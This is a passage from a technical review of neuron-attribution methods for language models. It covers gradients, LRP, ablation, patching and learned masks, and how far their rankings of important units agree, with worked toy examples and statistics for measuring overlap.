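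Arora and colleagues list further versions that scale the model's input and track how each neuron changes. One multiplies a neuron's average gradient by its total change, even if most of that change happened on a small part of the path. Two studies that both report integrated gradients may therefore have calculated different scores.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each step, it divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a logit of 10 is the sum of 7 from one neuron and 3 from another, the neurons receive 7 and 3. LRP then divides each amount among that neuron's inputs, so the shares in each layer add up to 10.

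Sums are easy to divide in this way, but a transformer's other operations need special rules. Arora's team used RelP, a close relative of LRP. During the backward pass, RelP treats the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the nonlinear part of the activation function as constants, fixed at their values on the prompt. The remaining network is linear except for one kind of multiplication, and on a linear network, activation times gradient gives the same result as integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

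The exception is the product of two terms in a gated feed-forward block. If a neuron's activation is $h=g\cdot u$, activation times gradient assigns $h$ to both $g$ and $u$, which doubles the total. RelP uses the half rule from LRP, which halves the gradient at each such product.

RelP needs only one backward pass, while Arora's team used ten for integrated gradients. Its weakness is that it holds the attention weights fixed, so its scores leave out any effect a unit has on the answer by changing which tokens the model attends to. Eswar and colleagues used AttnLRP, a different version with rules made for attention, so "LRP" also refers to more than one calculation.

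### What to put in place of an activation

Interventions avoid these approximations because they run the altered model. But the researcher still has to choose the replacement value, and each choice involves an assumption about what the model would do without the unit's information.

Zero ablation relies on the assumption that an activation of zero carries no information. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually 5 and rises to 6 when the concept is present. Only the extra 1 carries information about the concept, but zeroing removes the other 5 as well. The later layers were trained with this neuron near 5 and may never have received a zero from it. Any damage may then come from the unfamiliar state of the network and have little to do with the concept. Eswar and colleagues discuss this objection for zeroed rows. Chang's team excluded the lowest layer from its zeroing experiments because dropping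 neurons there harmed everything the model had memorised.

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which for this neuron is between 5 and 6. This keeps the neuron in its normal range, but the method relies on the average being neutral with respect to the concept. If half of the inputs in the dataset have the concept, the average is 5.5, and on an input with the concept the ablation removes only half of the extra activation. When researchers replace thousands of units with their averages at once, they may also create a combination of activations that no real input produces.

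Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input, so the model has produced every value used. The method assumes that the other input is a suitable comparison. Swapping activations between "The parents" and "The children" would not test for grammatical number, because both are plural. A unit with the same activation on both inputs scores zero, no matter how much the model depends on it. For a well-matched pair this is what the researcher wants, but the score then applies only to the difference between those two inputs.

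### Activation patching and causal tracing

Activation patching is resample ablation with a matched pair of prompts. One version, causal tracing, restores activations to a run that lacks the relevant information. The following example uses invented numbers.

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on "The parents", save the activation of every unit, and record the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose it is 4.
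2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on "The parent" and record the same difference. Suppose it is −4.
3. **Restored run.** Run the model on "The parent" again, but set one unit to the value saved from the clean run and let the later layers recompute. If the difference rises from −4 to −1, the unit has recovered 3 of the 8 points between the two runs, so it scores 3/8.
4. **Repeat** the restored run for every unit, and rank the units by their scores.

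Researchers can also do the reverse and put corrupted activations into the clean run, as Kramár's team does. The team calls this noising and the restoring version denoising. The choice matters if two units each hold a full copy of the information. Noising can miss both, as can any ablation of one unit at a time. Denoising is more likely to find them because restoring either one may be enough to bring the answer back.

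### Learned masks

Intervening on one unit at a time can miss groups of units that matter only together. Sajjad and colleagues note that testing every combination is infeasible. BERT's feed-forward neurons alone form about 680 million pairs.

Learned masks look for a good group by training. Chang's team adapted two of them from network pruning, which removes units from a model to make it smaller. In Slimming, every neuron's activation is multiplied by a mask value $m_i$ that starts at 1. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the mask values, keeping them between 0 and 1, to minimise

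$$\ell(m)+\lambda\sum_i|m_i|.$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on the text it should still produce. The second term pushes mask values down, so a neuron's mask value stays high only if lowering it would increase the loss by more than it would reduce the penalty. The final mask values are the scores.

Many mask values fall between 0 and 1, but a researcher must either keep or remove each neuron. Hard Concrete reduces this mismatch by drawing mask values at random between 0 and 1 during training. It then stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This produces many values of exactly 0 or 1, while training can still adjust how likely each neuron is to stay. The penalty depends on how many neurons stay instead of the size of their mask values.

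A mask accounts for the neurons' joint effect, which no one-at-a-time score does. But training favours a small set of neurons that is enough to produce the text. If the model has two copies of the information, Hard Concrete can lower its penalty by keeping one and dropping the other, which then gets a low score. Both methods scale activations towards zero, so they also share the assumption behind zero ablation. Chang and colleagues found both sensitive to settings such as $\lambda$ and the learning rate, which they tuned on five sequences.

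### What each method costs

The table gives the number of model passes needed to score $N$ units for one prompt or one matched pair. The last column shows how long Chang's team took to score every neuron of Pythia-6.9B for one memorised passage on a single graphics card.

| Method | Passes | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1 forward | 0.3 seconds |
| Activation times gradient, RelP | 1 forward, 1 backward | – |
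| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | – |
| Learned mask with $T$ training steps | $T$ forward, $T$ backward | 12 seconds (Slimming), 1 minute (Hard Concrete) |
| Integrated gradients with $m$ steps | $m$ forward, $m$ backward for each path | 43 minutes |
| Zeroing one unit at a time | $N+1$ forward | 8.5 hours |
| Activation patching one unit at a time | $N+2$ forward | – |

Integrated gradients took so long because Chang's team ran a separate path for every layer and for each of the 48 tokens that the model had to reproduce. Using more than 20 steps did not improve the results. Zeroing one neuron at a time for all of the about 500 passages would have taken about six months, so the team left it out for this model. There are even more cases to test if a researcher wants to know at which token a neuron matters. Kramár's team counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position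 for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues run attribution patching first, because it takes less computation, and then check the units with activation patching, starting from the highest estimates. This removes units wrongly ranked near the top, but a unit whose estimate is wrongly near zero may never get checked. To account for this, they also patch random groups of the remaining units, which gives a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

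Zeroing each of GPT-2 Large's roughly 184,000 feed-forward neurons on 2,000 hateful comments would take about 370 million forward passes. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) replaces the comments with one input. It averages the model's final-layer activations over all the comments into one vector, feeds that vector into the model as if it were a token, and zeroes each neuron once. A neuron's score is the sum of the resulting changes in the log-probabilities of hate-related words.

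This saves a lot of computation but gives weaker evidence than ordinary ablation. The first layer does not normally receive a vector from the last layer. The calculation also goes directly from the altered block to the output, so it leaves out what the later layers would have done.

The baselines that need the least compute come from pruning. Magnitude is the average absolute weight in a neuron row. Wanda, in the version that Eswar and colleagues apply to rows, is $\sum_j|W_{ij}|\,\mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$, which multiplies each absolute weight by the typical size of its input. Neither uses an output score, so a high value is not evidence that a row affects the concept.

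### A hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora's team combined several of these techniques to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. They used four sentence templates, from simple ones such as "The parents" to ones with a distracting second noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they scored the neurons on 300 matched pairs, then tested the highest-scoring neurons as a set on 40 new pairs.

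The team first replaced the activation of every feed-forward neuron outside the set with its average and measured how much of the logit difference remained. Then they did the same to only the neurons in the set. A perfect set would preserve the whole difference in the first test and leave none in the second. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200, chosen by RelP, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. These sets are a tiny fraction of the candidates, because the model has more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons and the team counted each neuron separately at each token position.

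Both the unit and the attribution method contributed to this result. When the team scored the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output instead of the neurons inside it, they needed about 100 times as many units. When they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, they needed even fewer neurons, about as many as the features they needed from a sparse autoencoder. Earlier researchers had often concluded that neurons were too tangled to be useful for this kind of work, but many of them had scored the block's output.

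Only some of the neurons in the set represent number. One responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another responds just before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch, which has more to do with choosing a verb than with number. Gradient methods and interventions find any neuron that affects the output score, including those that turn the information into a word.

The attention blocks also kept working normally during the test, so the neurons did not produce agreement by themselves. When the team replaced the neurons in the set, the model lost its preference for the correct verb, but a probe might still have detected from the other neurons whether the subject was singular or plural.

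## Measuring how far the rankings agree

Someone who plans to edit a top-k set needs to know how much the set depends on the choice of attribution method. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods for explaining single predictions often disagreed about which input features mattered most, and they named this the disagreement problem. For units inside a network, published overlaps between methods' top-k sets range from a few per cent to about two thirds. Part of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count overlap and how long their lists are.

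### Overlap, correlation and votes

Suppose two methods each list $k$ units and the lists have $m$ units in common. The shared fraction is $s=m/k$, and the Jaccard overlap is $J=m/(2k-m)$. Each number gives the other:

$$J=\frac{s}{2-s},\qquad s=\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

Two lists of 100 neurons with 66 in common contain 134 distinct neurons, so they share 66 per cent of their neurons but have a Jaccard overlap of 66/134, or 0.49. The Jaccard overlap is lower than the percentage shared unless the lists are identical or have nothing in common.

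Jaccard overlap, the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units across both lists, changes in large steps when the lists are short. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studied the attention heads that determine whether a model answers from its prompt or its stored knowledge. It compared the top 10 heads before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, and found overlaps of 0.67 to 0.82, meaning that 8 or 9 of the 10 heads stayed the same.

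Neither measure takes account of the order within a list or of anything outside it. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If $d_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s positions in two rankings of $N$ units without ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they have no relation, and −1 when one reverses the other. But $\rho$ can be almost 1 even when the top-k sets have no units in common. For example, two rankings of 1,000 units might be identical except that the top ten units in one hold places 11 to 20 in the other, and vice versa. Each of these 20 units has moved ten places, so $\rho$ is 0.99999, yet the two top-10 sets share no units. Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of units that both rankings put in the same order, has the same weakness.

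The gap also appears in real data. Pandere and colleagues scored the connections between components in the original and tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-3B. The rank correlation between the two models was about 0.7, but their top 50 connections had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.39. For removal, the useful figure is the overlap in the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of units someone intends to edit.

With more than two methods, researchers can treat each method's ranking as a vote. Fan and colleagues' score, NeuronVote, adapts the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate more points for a higher place on each ballot.

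1. Set aside the method under test. Every other method gives points to the neurons in its top-k set, with the most for first place.
2. Add up the points and take the $k$ neurons with the highest totals as the consensus set.
3. Score the method under test by the Jaccard overlap between its own set and the consensus set.

Suppose one method ranks neurons A, B, C and another ranks B, D, A, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. B gets five points, A four, D two and C one, so the consensus set is B, A and D. A third method that lists A, B and C has two neurons in common with the consensus set, out of four distinct neurons across both, and scores 0.5. NeuronVote scores tend to be much higher than ordinary pairwise overlaps, so the two are not comparable.

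### What chance alone produces

If each list holds a fraction $p$ of all units and the lists are random, any unit on the first list has probability $p$ of being on the second. The expected shared fraction is therefore $p$, and the Jaccard overlap is about

$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

| Share of units on each list | Chance Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
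| 50% | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0.18 would be about 30 times the chance number of shared units on lists of 1 per cent, and no evidence of agreement at all on lists of 30 per cent. To compare lists of different lengths, one can rescale the shared fraction so that chance becomes 0 and identical lists stay at 1:

$$\kappa=\frac{s-p}{1-p}.$$

For two lists of equal length, this is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. A negative value means the lists share fewer units than random lists would.

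A significance test shows only whether sets of units overlap more than they would by chance. Pandere and colleagues calculated that the probability of random sets of heads overlapping as much as theirs did was below one in a hundred trillion, which rules out luck. But with hundreds of thousands of units, even a very small overlap can pass such a test.

Comparing the methods' lists with random lists drawn from the whole model may also overstate their agreement. Suppose two methods each pick 1 per cent of all units, but only from the same third of the layers. Each then picks 3 per cent of the units in those layers, so even if they choose at random within each layer, their lists will overlap by 3 per cent on average instead of 1. In general, if the methods pick $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ of the $n_\ell$ units in layer $\ell$, the number of shared units expected by chance is $\sum_\ell a_\ell b_\ell/n_\ell$.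 A layer-matched control uses this expected overlap as its baseline.

The overlap between lists for different concepts is another useful baseline, because some parts of a network are active whatever the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the parts that one method selected for six tasks. In Google's Gemma-2 models, a gradient method's component lists for any two tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00, and the lists for Boolean logic and for identifying an indirect object were identical. Lists of neurons overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for two closely related sets of science questions. Two methods could therefore agree almost perfectly about components without finding anything specific to a concept.

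### Six activation and probe methods

In 2023, Fan and colleagues compared six methods: Probeless, IoU, the L1, L2 and ElasticNet probes, and the Gaussian probe. They used BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, which are encoder models that turn text into activation vectors but do not write text. For each concept, they took the top 10, 30 and 50 of the 768 neurons in a layer. These are the averages for part-of-speech concepts in layers 1, 6 and 12 of BERT.

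| Method | Mean Jaccard overlap with the other methods | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| ElasticNet probe | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| L1 probe | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| L2 probe | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| IoU | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Random selection | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The random row matches the formula, which gives 0.007, 0.020 and 0.034 for the three list lengths, or 0.02 on average. Every method agrees with the others more than expected by chance, but the average agreement is low.

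Only the pairs of methods that agreed most shared over 60 per cent of their top neurons, although the paper's abstract gives that figure for the methods in general. Probeless and ElasticNet shared 66 per cent, and ElasticNet and L1 shared up to 64. The L2 probe shared at most 29 per cent with any other method. Probeless and IoU, both activation statistics, shared at most 30.

Even the 66 per cent figure could be either a shared fraction or a Jaccard overlap. Fan and colleagues define their pairwise figures as a plain intersection, in which case 66 per cent would equal a Jaccard overlap of 0.49. But the random lists in the same chart overlap by less than 3 per cent, which is below the 3.9 per cent expected by chance for a shared fraction and consistent with the 2.0 per cent expected for a Jaccard overlap. If the chart does show Jaccard overlaps, the best pair shared about 80 per cent of its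 neurons.

Agreement also varied by layer and model. In BERT, ElasticNet's NeuronVote score fell from 0.54 in layer 6 to 0.39 in layer 12, while Probeless's fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. The L2 probe scored lower on average than ElasticNet and L1 in BERT, but in the last layer of RoBERTa it scored 0.51, well above both. High overlap in one layer of one model is therefore weak evidence of high overlap in other layers or models.

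All six methods are activation statistics or probes, so their agreement does not indicate how far any of them would agree with methods based on gradients or interventions.

### Gradient methods compared with each other

Eswar and colleagues compared LRP, integrated gradients, and a consensus ranking that averages the two. When each list contained 30 per cent of the neuron rows, the mean pairwise Jaccard overlap was 0.63 to 0.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. However, two of the three pairs compare a method with an average that includes it. The overlap between LRP and integrated gradients themselves was 0.49 to 0.55, which means they shared 66 to 71 per cent of their rows, compared with the 30 per cent expected by chance.

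These rankings order rows by their importance for predicting the next word in ordinary text, not for encoding a concept. The lists also appear to hold the rows that each method ranked least important, which a developer would prune first. Someone looking for a concept needs the rows ranked most important.

For refusal, Eswar's team did compare the top of the rankings, and the agreement nearly disappeared. They took the top 1 per cent of rows under LRP and under integrated gradients, for five kinds of harmful request in four models, and the Jaccard overlap was between 0.03 and 0.06 in all 20 cases. This means that 6 to 11 of every 100 rows in one list were also in the other. The paper gives this figure as 3 to 6 because it treats the Jaccard overlap as the fraction of each list that is shared. In Llama-3.1-8B, where each list has about 13,800 rows, the two lists for hateful requests shared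 about 1,500. Two random lists of that size would share about 140.

In the same experiment, switching to another gradient method replaced more of the rows in Qwen3-8B than switching to a related concept did. LRP's rows for refusing hateful requests had an overlap of 0.45 with its rows for refusing requests about crime, so the change of concept replaced fewer than four in ten. For hateful requests alone, LRP and integrated gradients had an overlap of 0.05, which means the change of method replaced about nine in ten.

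A smaller change of method can also alter which units are selected. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade texts. They scored the connections between components by attribution patching, then replaced the ordinary gradients in the backward pass with LRP rules and changed nothing else. Over ten tasks, the two lists of 200 connections had a mean overlap of 0.43 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.41 in Gemma-3-12B, so about four in ten connections changed. The overlap on single tasks ranged from 0.20 to 0.60. The overlap between random lists almost never exceeded 0.06.

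When the team instead counted the components at either end of the connections, the mean overlap rose to about 0.55. Overlap is higher for coarser units partly because there are fewer to choose from.

### How far a method agrees with itself

A method run on a different sample of examples will not return exactly the same list, so two methods can't be expected to have an overlap of 1. Feldhus and colleagues split their examples into random halves, ran the same method on each half and compared the top 100 connections. For judging whether two sentences have similar meanings in Qwen2.5-7B, the halves had an overlap of 0.75 and the two methods had an overlap of 0.45, so the choice of method makes a real difference on that task. For grading restaurant and shop reviews in Gemma-3-12B, the overlaps were 0.47 between the halves and 0.50 between the two methods. The comparison is rough because the lists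 differ in length, but it suggests that the choice of method explains little of the disagreement on the grading task.

Eswar and colleagues recalculated their scores for next-word prediction on a general web corpus instead of Wikipedia articles. With 30 per cent of rows on each list, the LRP lists made from the two texts for Llama-3.1-8B overlapped by 0.65, and the integrated gradients lists by 0.77. LRP and integrated gradients had overlapped with each other by about 0.5 on the same text. Changing the text alone therefore produces a good part of the difference that one might attribute to the methods.

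Unless each method is also compared with itself, an overlap of 0.5 between two methods is hard to interpret. The methods could each produce consistent rankings but measure different things, or they could measure the same thing but produce inconsistent rankings.

### Comparisons across families

None of these studies applied all four of activation statistics, probes, gradients and interventions to the same model, concept and units, and such comparisons seem to be rare. The existing evidence covers two families of methods at a time, usually with an important limitation.

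For probes and gradients, the clearest case is still the one in eight top features that the two rankings by Tiwari and colleagues shared.

Eswar and colleagues compared each row's average absolute activation with two gradient methods, LRP and integrated gradients, again for next-word prediction and with 30 per cent of rows on each list. The Jaccard overlaps ranged from 0.01 to 0.21, and most were below the chance level of 0.18. The rank correlations were between −0.26 and −0.44, so rows with large activations tended to rank low on the gradient methods. However, average activation measures how active a row is in general. A statistic that contrasts examples with and without a concept, such as Probeless, might agree with gradients better.

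Pandere and colleagues checked a gradient score against path patching, an intervention that replaces what one component sends along a chosen route through the network. Across 20 heads, the rank correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 in six models, although none of the six correlations was statistically significant alone. The gradient score had also been used to choose the 20 heads, so the comparison could not show whether path patching would have ranked some other head first.

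The last comparison is between ablation and weight size, which pruning often uses as a proxy for importance. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" to mean a single weight. They ranked the weights of image classifiers by absolute size and by how much accuracy changed when they set each weight to zero. At best, the top tenths of the two rankings shared about 25 per cent of their weights, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. The paper also reports overlaps for later tenths, but these are hard to interpret because the formula used for them can give values above 1.

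Noise probably lowers this figure. In a large network, removing one weight barely changes accuracy, and Chen's team acknowledges that the ablation ranking is less reliable for its two larger networks. Large weights did matter as a group in one of those networks, where adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth cut accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. A ranking can therefore identify an influential group of units yet overlap little with a ranking that tests units one at a time.

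The table shows the main figures on a common scale. The last column gives $\kappa$, the agreement beyond chance. For the figures of Fan and colleagues, $\kappa$ is calculated by treating 66 per cent as a shared fraction.

| Comparison | Share of units listed | Jaccard overlap | Shared fraction | Chance Jaccard | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless and ElasticNet, parts of speech (Fan and colleagues) | 1–7% | 0.49 | 66% | 0.02 | 0.65 |
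| LRP and integrated gradients, next word (Eswar and colleagues) | 30% | 0.49–0.55 | 66–71% | 0.18 | 0.51–0.59 |
| LRP and integrated gradients, refusal (Eswar and colleagues) | 1% | 0.03–0.06 | 6–11% | 0.005 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Average activation and either gradient method, next word (Eswar and colleagues) | 30% | 0.01–0.21 | 2–34% | 0.18 | −0.41–0.06 |
| Weight size and ablation, image classes (Chen and colleagues) | 10% | 0.14 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.17 |

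The first two rows have the same Jaccard overlap at the low end, but the first shows stronger agreement because its lists are much shorter. The refusal lists share about ten times as many rows as random lists would, but they are still far closer to random than to identical.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Fan and colleagues built their voting scores on the hypothesis that neurons selected by several methods carry more information. Agreement is weaker evidence that the neurons are the right ones if the methods make the same mistakes, because they can then select the same wrong neurons.

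Suppose a model has 10,000 units, 100 of which encode a concept. Two methods each list 100 units and get 60 right. If their errors are independent, the second method will include about 60 per cent of the first method's 60 correct units, or 36. The two lists will rarely share a wrong unit, because each has only 40 wrong picks among 9,900 candidates. The lists therefore share about 36 of 164 distinct units, a Jaccard overlap of 0.22.

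Now suppose that both methods make identical errors. The overlap is 1.0, and each method still gets only 60 right.

Low agreement is useful when the lists' errors are independent, because the 36 shared units are almost all correct. A developer who edits only those units will still miss the other 64 correct ones. Combining the lists finds 84 of the 100 correct units but also includes about 80 incorrect ones. If the errors are identical, comparing the lists doesn't help, because the shared units are 60 right and 40 wrong, as in each list alone.

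Methods that use similar evidence are likely to make similar errors. In the attention blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, average activation and the pruning score Wanda had an overlap of 0.91, the highest of any pair that Eswar and colleagues compared in that model. Both rankings did badly when the team tested them by zeroing rows. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that, in a vote, a group of methods with near-identical rankings can lower the score of a method that finds something else. Two of their six methods, L1 and ElasticNet, differ by a single penalty term.

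If only one set of $k$ units is correct, disagreement between two methods limits their accuracy. A correct unit is counted twice only if both methods list it, so their numbers of correct units add up to at most $k$ plus the number of shared units. Their average accuracy is therefore at most $(1+s)/2$. For the refusal rows, where $s$ is at most 0.11, LRP and integrated gradients could average no more than 56 per cent. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, about a quarter to a third of the units each lists would be correct.

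That limit disappears if more than $k$ units carry the concept. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 units carry it, and each method lists 100 of them at random. Every listed unit is correct, yet the two lists share only about 10 units. Their Jaccard overlap is about 0.05, which is within the range for refusal.

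## Finding out why the rankings differ

Two rankings can disagree because one is wrong or because they measure different things. Their overlap alone doesn't reveal the reason. An invented network helps to identify it because the network's formula specifies what each unit does.

### Four methods pick four different units

The network has four units, A, B, C and D, and its output is

$$\text{output}=\min(C,1)+2D.$$

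C raises the output only until C reaches 1, and A and B don't affect the output. All four units have an average activation of 0 when the concept is absent. The table gives each unit's average activation when the concept is present, and also the unit's noise, which is the standard deviation around the average. The noise is independent between units and is the same with and without the concept. The last four columns are scores, and the gradient and ablation scores are calculated at the average activations.

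| Unit | Average with concept | Noise | Mean difference | Probe weight (relative) | Activation times gradient | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | **4** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | **10** | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | **1** |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | **0.6** | 0.6 |

The mean difference ranks A first, which has the largest activations. But A's noise is as large as its signal, so someone who guessed from A alone whether the concept was present would be right only 69 per cent of the time.

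The probe ranks B first. When each unit's activations are divided by its noise, the best linear probe weights each unit by its separation, which is the difference between its two average activations divided by its noise. B's separation is 10, so a cut-off halfway between its two averages would misclassify about one example in 3.5 million.

Zero ablation ranks C above D. The output is 1.6 at the average activations, and it falls by 1 without C and by 0.6 without D. Activation times gradient ranks D above C, because the effect of C is saturated at an activation of 3 and the output's slope with respect to C is zero there. Averaging over many examples barely helps, since C falls below 1 on only about 2 per cent of the examples with the concept. Integrated gradients gives the same ranking as ablation. As C rises from 0 to 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so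 C scores 3 × 1/3, or 1.

If a developer zeroes C and D, the output is 0 on every input, but B still encodes the concept almost perfectly, and further training might connect B to the output. If the developer zeroes A and B instead, the output does not change, and a probe can still read the concept from C and D with 94 per cent accuracy. The developer would have to zero all four units to remove both the encoded and the used information, and no method ranks all four near the top.

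### Two units that back each other up

Suppose a network has two units, E and F, and outputs $\min(E+F,1)$. Both units are 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. When the concept is present, zeroing either unit alone leaves the output at 1, while zeroing both reduces it to 0. Ablating one unit at a time therefore gives E and F the same score as A and B, which really do nothing.

Other methods give E and F different scores:

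- Activation times gradient gives each unit 0, because the sum of 2 is well past the limit.
- Integrated gradients gives each unit 0.5 if both scale up together. In the version that Dai and colleagues used, one unit scales while the other stays at 1, and the score is 0.
- Denoising starts from a run with both units at 0. Restoring either one brings back the whole output, so each scores 1.

Mean ablation can miss the pair even when both units are ablated together. If half of the examples have the concept, each unit averages 0.5, so replacing both with their averages leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged.

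In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an OR gate, because either unit alone is enough. In an AND gate, such as $\max(E+F-1,0)$, the output needs both units, so ablating either one removes the output entirely and restoring only one has no effect. They proved that noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run, recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising does the reverse. A gradient estimate in the noising direction finds no part of an OR gate. Using both directions helps distinguish the gates, because a connection found only by denoising probably belongs to an OR gate, and one found only by noising probably belongs to an AND gate.

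Patching in a value from a contrasting prompt and ablating that value (setting it to zero) can also give opposite results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a model can hold redundant copies of a signal such that patching any one copy flips the answer, but ablating any one copy does not.

All these scores for E depend on F's state. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a general property of activation patching. A component's patching score includes its interactions with other components, and these interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. The interactions are negligible only if the model is nearly linear between the two activations.

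### Six causes and a check for each

Several of the reasons rankings differ in real networks also appear in the toy cases. A developer with two conflicting rankings can test for each of these reasons on a few dozen units.

| Cause | Quick check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Information encoded but unused | Replace the unit's value with one from an example without the concept, alone and together with other high scorers | The output never changes |
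| Correlated units | Correlate units on one list with units on the other, using only examples that have the concept | Different units have nearly the same activations |
| Saturation | Recalculate the gradient at a quarter and a half of the activation | The slope is near zero at full activation but not below it |
| Backup units | Ablate high scorers in pairs and groups, and compare noising with denoising | The joint effect is much larger than the sum of the single effects |
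| Several concepts in one unit | Score the unit for other concepts too | It scores highly for several of them |
| Different examples, layers or cut-offs | Rerun one method with the other's settings | The overlap rises |

The check for correlated units has to use only examples that contain the concept, because any two units that respond to the concept will correlate across the full dataset. In the toy network, B and C have a correlation of 0.82 over a balanced set of examples, although their noise is independent. On examples with the concept, the correlation is zero. For the same reason, B can predict the output well without influencing it.

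A unit that appears unused may be a backup, so the order of ablations matters. Zeroing B has no effect even after C has been zeroed, whereas zeroing E has an effect once F has been zeroed. Real networks contain both unused units and backups. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied transformers that predict closing brackets and found that a probe could read distance information that the predictions did not depend on. To rule out the possibility that this information was spread over more dimensions than the probe had covered, the study repeated the ablation with progressively larger sets of dimensions.

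Testing pairs is feasible for a short list, since 20 units form only 190 pairs. Tests on one unit at a time can miss an interaction entirely. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves this for idealised pairs of sites in which one feeds the other. If the connection only rescales its input and adds a constant, patching one site at a time can miss even a term that multiplies two activations. If the connection is a softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into proportions, no polynomial interaction can go undetected.

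A unit that encodes several concepts causes disagreement because methods treat the other concepts differently. One reason is the choice of negative examples, as with neurons that respond to "note" in any sense. Activation size can also matter. In one Llama neuron that Haider and colleagues examined, typical activations went with technology news, lower ones with world news and sport, and higher ones with business. A method that ranks stories from highest to lowest activation, such as average precision, would probably score this neuron poorly for technology because business stories would come first. A method that tests for a characteristic activation range would score it higher.

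A wider cut-off lengthens the list of units and can also make it less specific to the concept. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected neurons for a range of tasks at cut-offs from 0.05 to 5 per cent. According to the study, wider cut-offs add weakly scored neurons that many tasks share, which hides the difference between related and unrelated tasks.

### Backup behaviour after ablation

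In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* reported that ablating one attention layer in a language model increased the effect of another, which partly made up for the loss. Ablation therefore measures a component's importance after other components have partly compensated for its removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation across ordinary pretraining text, but it was imperfect and varied between attention heads.

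Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of the units that compensate for an ablation were already active and opposing the ablated unit, not switched on in response to the damage as the name "self-repair" suggests. They call these units counterweights. For example, suppose a neuron adds 3 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1. Deleting the first neuron removes both the 3 and the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2. A score for the neuron's direct contribution gives 3 and ablation gives 2, and both are correct.

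Ahmad's team varied the strength of the intervention to tell counterweights from spare parts. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to values between those on a true statement and its false counterpart, and measured how much each later unit contributed. A spare part's contribution should stay flat until the unit switches on, whereas a counterweight's should change in proportion to the intervention. Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three strengths also predicted those at two others fairly well.

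The study covers one task and only units chosen for their connection to words about truth, so it does not show that all backup behaviour works this way. Its measure of intervention strength is more widely useful. Ahmad's team assigns +1 to the normal activation, −1 to the activation on the opposite prompt, and 0 to the midpoint. For a neuron whose activation is 6 with the concept and 5 without it, mean ablation over balanced examples has a strength of 0, but zero ablation has a strength of −11. For unit C in the toy network, which goes from 3 to 0, zero ablation has a strength of −1. Zeroing every unit therefore intervenes more strongly on some units than on others, and a unit can rank highly because its intervention was extreme.

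Backup behaviour may depend on a model's training data. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) found compensation between attention heads in models trained on hierarchically structured data, but not in models trained on a flat version of the data.

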